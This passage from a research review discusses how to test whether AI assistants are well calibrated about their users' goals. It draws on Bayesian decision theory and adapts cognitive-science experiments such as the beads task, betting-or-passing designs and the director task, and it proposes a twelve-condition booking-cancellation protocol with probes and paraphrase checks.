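A well-calibrated belief in a separate program doesn't help predict the assistant's behaviour if the assistant acts on something else. CLIPS avoids this problem because a program chooses the action directly from the belief. In Ma and colleagues' system, a language model chooses the action and is given both the list of likely goals and the whole conversation, so it can disregard the list and follow its own reading of the conversation.

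Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, prevent this by hiding the conversation from the language model, so that its only information about the situation is the posterior. They rely on a standard result in decision theory that the best action depends on past observations only through the posterior. They report that this design improved results, calibration and consistency in two simulated tasks whose rules were known in advance.

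The result guarantees only that a good choice is possible, and the language model may still make a bad one. It also assumes that the list of possible situations includes everything that matters. If a shopper mentions a nut allergy and the program tracks only price and brand, the posterior won't change and the language model will get no information about the allergy. Giving the model the conversation would supply that information, but the model could then choose without using the posterior again.

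Letting the language model override the belief can even improve recommendations. In Ling and colleagues' assistant, a language model often makes the final recommendation after rereading the conversation. When the researchers had the assistant recommend the item with the highest probability instead, it found the right item less often, probably because the language model had used details that the similarity scores did not capture.

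Tsvilodub and colleagues had to implant beliefs in the network to find out whether a model used them. With an explicit belief, researchers can swap two probabilities in the prompt and see whether the action changes. Li and colleagues have indirect evidence that a model uses beliefs it writes out. In 98% of cases, the model recommended the film with the highest written score, although the score and the recommendation could both have come directly from the conversation. The model's mistakes in the circuit task are better evidence. In 15 of its failures, the written belief contained a wrong bit that the replies had ruled out, and in 12 of those the final answer repeated the error.

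A belief stored outside the language model can limit what the model does, even if the model doesn't use it. Suppose a user asks to cancel one of Friday's bookings, and canceling the wrong one would cause serious problems. If a separate program assigns only a 70% probability to the most likely booking, it can block the cancellation and ask the user which one they mean. The language model still sees the whole conversation, but it can't cancel a booking when the program's probability is too low.

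## How could experiments from cognitive science test an assistant's uncertainty?

To test whether an assistant is overconfident about its user, researchers need situations in which they know how confident it should be. Psychologists have built many such situations for people, usually with few possible answers and clues of known strength. Four of their experiments would adapt well to testing an assistant. The human versions often recorded only a ranking or a choice, so the new versions would also need to record a probability.

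### Choices that reveal a little or a lot

Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o 47 choices between groups of sweets. The choices came from an experiment with 85 students in Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*. About half the students ranked these choices by how strongly each suggested a liking for one sweet, X, and the rest ranked choices between electric shocks. Somebody who takes X over four other single sweets probably likes it a lot, but somebody who takes a bag with X and three other sweets over a bag with only one sweet may just want more sweets.

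The Bayesian prediction comes from the softmax rule with β = 1. In a worked example, each sweet is worth either 1 or 2 to the person choosing, and the prior probability that X is worth 2 is 40%.

| What the person chose | Probability that X is worth 2 |
|---|---|
| X and A, over X and B | 40% |
| X and A, over B alone | 45% |
| X alone, over A alone | 51% |
| X alone, over A alone or B alone | 56% |

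The full model's ranking of the 47 choices correlated at 0.98 with the students' average ranking for sweets, and at 0.90 or 0.93 for shocks, depending on how the model compared people's preferences.

In a version for an assistant, simulated shoppers would choose between baskets, and the assistant would state the probability that a shopper strongly likes a certain product. The experimenters would set the prior and β, and show the assistant examples of how reliably these shoppers choose. An assistant is miscalibrated if its answer moves away from 40% when both baskets contain the product, or if it moves too far in the other cases. If it answered 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% in the four cases above, it would rank them correctly but be 39 percentage points too confident in the last case. An assistant that assumed β = 4 would answer 77% in that case instead of the correct 56%.

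### Drawing beads until ready to decide

In the *beads task*, which is similar to the experiment with bags of chips, participants draw beads from one of two jars and decide when they have seen enough to say which jar it is. Lu, Yi and Zhang (2019), in *Autistic traits influence the strategic diversity of information sampling*, gave it to 104 adults. The two jars held pink and blue beads in opposite ratios, either 60:40 and 40:60 or 80:20 and 20:80. Participants could draw up to 20 beads, and a right answer earned 10 points, minus 0, 0.1 or 0.4 points for each bead drawn.

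Bayes' rule determines how sure a participant should be after each bead. Two pink beads make the mostly pink jar 94% likely with the 80:20 jars, but only 69% likely with the 60:40 jars. When to stop drawing also depends on the cost of each bead. *Theory of Choice in Bandit, Information Sampling and Foraging Tasks* compares the value of deciding now with the expected value of drawing again, minus the cost of the bead. If participants had to fix the number of beads in advance at 0.4 points each, the best number would be three with the 80:20 jars but only one with the 60:40 jars, where more beads would add too little evidence to justify their cost. People did well overall, with 94% of the best possible expected score, but they drew too few beads when beads were free or cheap and too many when they were expensive.

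For an assistant, a shopper's past purchases could replace the beads. One type of shopper buys the cheaper product 80% of the time and the other type 20% of the time. The assistant pays to look up each purchase and states how likely each type is before it stops. If it claims to be 99% sure after seeing two purchases of the cheaper product, it is overconfident. *The relationship between jumping to conclusions and social cognition in first-episode psychosis* describes an existing version of the task in which comments about a person, such as "kind" or "greedy", replace the beads.

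People who stop drawing beads early aren't necessarily overconfident. Clinical researchers often treat a decision after two beads or fewer as extreme haste, as *Jumping to Conclusions Style along the Continuum of Delusions* explains. But in the common version with 85:15 jars, two beads of the same colour already make one jar 97% likely. People may also find drawing beads a burden. *Cost Evaluation During Decision-Making in Patients at Early Stages of Psychosis* compared 31 people with early symptoms of psychosis with 31 healthy volunteers. The patients drew fewer beads, and a model fitted to their decisions suggested that they treated drawing as more of a burden than the volunteers did, even when beads were free. An assistant might likewise ask too few questions because it overestimates how much they annoy people, even if it is perfectly calibrated about what people want.

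### Betting on a guess or passing

Animals can't state a percentage, so researchers infer their confidence from what they will risk or how long they will wait. For example, rats wait longer for a reward when they are more confident in their decision, according to *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025). Other experiments let an animal either take a test or skip it for a reward that doesn't depend on the answer.

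If a right guess gains one point, a wrong guess loses L points and passing scores zero, a Bayesian subject should guess only when its confidence is above L/(1 + L). That threshold is 50% for a loss of one point, 75% for three and 90% for nine. Researchers can estimate a subject's confidence by raising the loss until the subject passes.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* applied this kind of experiment to GPT-4o, using 1,000 multiple-choice factual questions. The model got 64% right when it had to answer every question. When it could decline, it declined 57% and got 69% of the rest right. It was about equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence, measured beforehand, was 77%.

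The researchers then steered the activations of Gemma 3 27B from low to high confidence, which reduced the share of questions it declined from 67% to 7%. They attribute about two thirds of the effect to changed confidence and a quarter to a changed rule for when to answer. This split is doubtful because their measure of confidence included the probability of declining, which is the choice it was supposed to explain.

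In a betting experiment about users, the assistant would name the goal it thinks the user has, then bet that it is right or pass. If it accepts bets that are worthwhile only above 90% confidence but wins just 70% of them, it is either overconfident or ignoring the possible loss. To help tell which, researchers should also ask it for a probability in a separate run without the bet.

Confidence may also reflect how hard a type of question usually is. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested 20 models on six benchmarks to see whether differences in two models' confidence matched differences in their performance. The relationship collapsed once they removed the questions on which all models agreed. By contrast, *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) found that most models' decisions to answer a question or delegate it depended partly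 on their own earlier uncertainty, even after controlling for surface features of the question. To test uncertainty about a user, researchers could keep the request the same and change only what the user said before it. If the assistant's confidence stays the same, it is probably judging the type of request rather than this user.

### Objects that only one person can see

In the *director task*, which the psychologist Boaz Keysar and colleagues published in 2000, two people sit on opposite sides of a set of open shelves. Some compartments have a back panel, so only the participant can see what is in them. The other person, the director, asks for "the small candle". The participant can see three candles, but the smallest is hidden from the director, who must therefore mean the smaller of the other two. Participants often looked at the hidden candle first, and sometimes reached for it.

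By Bayes' rule, the hidden candle should get almost no probability, because a director who doesn't know about it wouldn't ask for it. The probability should rise if the director may have learned about it some other way.

Assistants often have access to things their users can't see. Suppose a user asks an assistant to delete "the oldest draft". The user can open drafts from March and May, and the assistant can also open one from January. If there is a 10% chance that the user knows about the January draft, and anyone who knows about it would mean that one, the assistant should be 90% sure that the user means March. An assistant that gives January a 60% chance is relying too much on what it can see itself. But an assistant could also choose March every time because it follows a rule never to touch files the user can't open. Some test cases should therefore include a message in which a colleague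 tells the user about the January draft, which should make January much more likely.

### A protocol with twelve conditions

A single experiment could combine the strengths of these tests. It could use the earlier example of a user who types "cancel Friday's booking" and has booked both a restaurant table and a hotel room. Users mean each booking equally often overall, but each user has made a remark that points to one of them. The remark points to the right booking for 60% of users in the weak condition, 80% in the medium condition, and 95% in the strong condition. In each condition, a calibrated assistant that knows these rates should assign the matching probability to the booking the remark points to.

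The assistant must either cancel a booking or ask which one the user means, and the user always answers truthfully. Cancelling the right booking scores 1 point. The experimenters vary the score for cancelling the wrong one (0 or −5) and the deduction for asking (0.1 or 0.5), and tell the assistant both values. If the assistant's confidence that it has the right booking is p, cancelling without asking has an expected score of p when a mistake scores 0, and 6p − 5 when a mistake scores −5. Asking and then cancelling the right booking scores 0.9 or 0.5, depending on the deduction. The table shows the best response in each of the 12 conditions.

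| Value of a mistake | Cost of a question | Cancel only above | Weak clue | Medium clue | Strong clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 90% | Ask | Ask | Cancel |
| 0 | 0.5 | 50% | Cancel | Cancel | Cancel |
| −5 | 0.1 | 98% | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| −5 | 0.5 | 92% | Ask | Ask | Cancel |

In one copy of each conversation, the researchers ask the assistant for the probability that the user means each booking. They let it choose what to do in a separate copy, because asking for a number might make it more careful. There they also use a linear probe to read its belief from the activations at the end of the user's request. They should train the probe on other conversations with known posteriors and compare it with a classifier given only the text. With 100 differently worded conversations in each condition, or 1,200 in total, the measured share of conversations in which the assistant asks a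 question would have a standard error of at most five percentage points per condition.

In an easier version, the experimenters could tell the assistant what percentage of people with each goal give each clue, so it only has to apply the percentages. In a harder version, the assistant sees natural remarks and has to estimate how often people with each goal make them, while the experimenters measure the actual rates. An assistant that does well only in the easier version has trouble estimating likelihoods.

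### Wrong belief, or right belief badly used?

Suppose a mistake scores 0, asking a question lowers the score by 0.1, and the assistant cancels the table after a medium clue. It should have asked. If it says it is 95% sure and the probe also reads about 95%, its belief is wrong, because cancelling would be the right choice at that level of confidence. If both measures are about 80%, it has the right belief but makes the wrong choice given that belief.

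Its choices in the other conditions can support the diagnosis. When a mistake loses 5 points and a question loses 0.1, an assistant that is 95% sure should still ask, since the threshold for canceling is 98%. An assistant that ignores the stakes will cancel, and lose 1.1 points on average compared with asking. But an assistant that is 99% sure would also cancel, so choices alone can't distinguish the two.

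The three measures may disagree. If the assistant says 95%, but the probe reads 80% and its choices fit a belief of 80%, the error is probably only in its stated confidence. Its belief should also stay the same however serious a mistake would be. If it says 80% when a mistake would be harmless and 60% when a mistake would be serious, it is mixing caution into its probability.

The experimenters can then tell the assistant that the right probability is 80%. An assistant whose only fault was a wrong belief should start asking, while one that ignores the stakes will still cancel. They should also give it the same choice as a plain bet, with no user or booking. If it gets that wrong too, its problem is weighing gains and losses in general. If researchers can change the model's activations, they could also implant a belief and see whether the choice changes to match. Together, these steps would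 test the three layers of Bayesian decision making that Tsvilodub and colleagues distinguish: the belief, the weighing of options by expected utility, and the final choice.

### Is "not enough information" an allowed answer?

The result may depend on which answers the assistant can give. *MuSeToM* (Chan, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell when evidence should change someone's mind. In one of its 2,415 items, Noor believes that a pitcher contains oat milk. If she tastes almond in the foam, she should conclude that the pitcher contains almond milk. If she only sees a carton of almond milk nearby, the correct answer is that her belief doesn't change.

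When clues were relevant but too weak to change the belief, 18 models said on average that it had changed in 48% of cases. This is ambiguous evidence of over-updating, the opposite of what the small models did in the flight task, because the carton should make Noor a little less sure. Chan and colleagues note that "no change" doesn't rule out a small drop in confidence, so a model that answers "yes" because Noor's confidence would fall from 90% to 70% may have understood her correctly. When the models could choose between several beliefs, 49% of their answers after weak clues were that she would adopt the new belief, which is clearer evidence of over-updating. Another 26% were that she would be unsure.

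The researchers also gave four models 90 of the items with and without a third option, that there was not enough information to tell whether the belief had changed. With the original wording, this option reduced "changed" answers from 42% to 35% after weak clues, but from 77% to 59% after clues that were strong enough, so it made models more hesitant even when they should have been sure. In the booking protocol, researchers should run both versions and count "can't tell" separately, because it could mean a 50% estimate or a refusal to estimate.

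Small changes in an instruction can matter as much. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* also told models to decline to answer when their confidence was below a given threshold. The prompt written for GPT-4o barely worked on Gemma 3 27B, which declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma decline most often at a threshold of 100%. That shows what Gemma can do with a favourable prompt, but a test of an assistant should report results for every paraphrase, since users won't choose their wording so carefully.

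### Graded ratings, unfamiliar items and real users

A single correct answer can hide reasonable disagreement, so some of the models' apparent errors on *MuSeToM* are answers that a sensible person might give. For 147 of its 477 weak clues, one of the three annotators at first thought the belief should change. In 59% of these cases, models answered that it had changed, compared with 43% of the cases where the annotators all agreed.

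Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, collected graded ratings instead. In one of their 271 items, Bo asks Aya whether he can help with anything, and she says she thinks Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks. Her answer implies that Bo could buy them, until she adds that Cai must have got round to it by now. People used a seven-point scale to rate how likely the implied claim was with and without the added remark.

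Such ratings can show whether an assistant's belief moves most where people's beliefs do, but not whether 80% is the right number. The researchers adjusted each person's ratings for how that person used the scale, which also removes differences in overall confidence, and they scored the models only on the direction of the change. They also found that models could often identify the implied claim without the context or the remark that implied it, presumably because the claim was plausible anyway. In the booking protocol, deleting the user's clue should return the assistant to 50%. If it doesn't, the assistant's confidence comes from something other than the clue.

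Models may also have seen the test before. Papers on the beads task often use the same ratios, and some print the exact order of the beads. Unusual ratios would help expose a memorized answer. After two beads of the same colour, the right answer is 97% for 85:15 jars but 88% for 73:27 jars. Chan and colleagues asked models to recite or continue the stories they had adapted, and found no matches. This makes word-for-word memorization unlikely, but a model could still have learned how such puzzles usually end.

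Researchers can know what a simulated user wants, but simulated users may be more consistent and cooperative than real ones. Researchers could instead give real people a card with a goal, such as cancelling a table reservation, and let them write to the assistant in their own words. The researchers would still know the goal, and the clues to it would be natural. A second group could bring their own goals and confirm afterwards which action they wanted. If an assistant is calibrated with the first group but not the second, likely reasons include that some people in the second group are unsure what they want or change their minds during the conversation.

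### Does the right answer show the right process?

An assistant could pass all these tests without reasoning about its user as people do. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) distinguish between matching people's answers and matching the computation behind them. They imagine an engineer who programs a robot to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot passes the mirror test, which psychologists use to test whether an animal or a child recognizes its own reflection, even though the robot doesn't recognize its own.

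They also describe a multiplication program that only looks up answers in a table. Whenever it fails, somebody adds the missing answer, so its score rises but its method stays the same. They worry that companies similarly update their models on published test questions, and recommend testing openly available models that no longer change.

*MuSeToM* and most similar benchmarks score answers. Hu and colleagues would prefer tests designed around a proposed computation, such as inverse planning. For instance, a model might learn from scenes where someone saves effort by crossing a bridge, then have to interpret scenes where someone saves effort by going through a hole in a barrier.

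In 2024, the psychologist Michal Kosinski posed a dilemma, which *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) summarizes. Either the standard tests are valid and language models that pass them have a theory of mind, or the models don't have one and psychologists need to reconsider the tests. The robot example is a good reply because it shows that a test can be valid for children but not for a machine built to pass it. The reply is less convincing when a model passes many different tests that nobody prepared it for, since each new test rules out more shortcuts.

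Jern and colleagues also ranked the 47 choices between sweets only by how surprising each one was, which leaves out most of Bayes' rule. This ranking still had a correlation of 0.74 with the students' ranking. It failed on cases such as a choice among four bags that all contained X. That choice counts as surprising because a random chooser would pick the same bag only a quarter of the time, but it reveals nothing about X.

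Harder tests aren't always better. In one well-known test, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Several earlier models correctly said that she would expect chocolate, but gave the same answer when the bag was transparent. Critics took this as proof that the models used a shallow method, but Hu and colleagues point out that people also do worse on such variants. A model might fail because it didn't work out that a transparent bag lets her see the popcorn, which has little to do with understanding other minds. Written tests can also mislead by what they mention. A sentence saying that the user can't open the January draft draws attention to that draft, so a written director task should list the access rights for every file.

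Another objection is that nobody knows exactly which computation people use, so "the same process as people" is a vague target for now. Besides inverse planning, Hu and colleagues mention that people might imagine what they would do themselves, or link visible features directly to mental states.

For calibration, how an assistant reaches an estimate matters mainly because it affects what happens in new situations. An assistant that reaches the right 80% through a shortcut serves the user as well as one that gets there by planning, provided that it is still right when the conversation becomes unusual. Success in one task is weak evidence that it will be. For example, Guiomar and colleagues gave their four-button game to models that other researchers had trained on records of human choices, and those models did little better than guessing.
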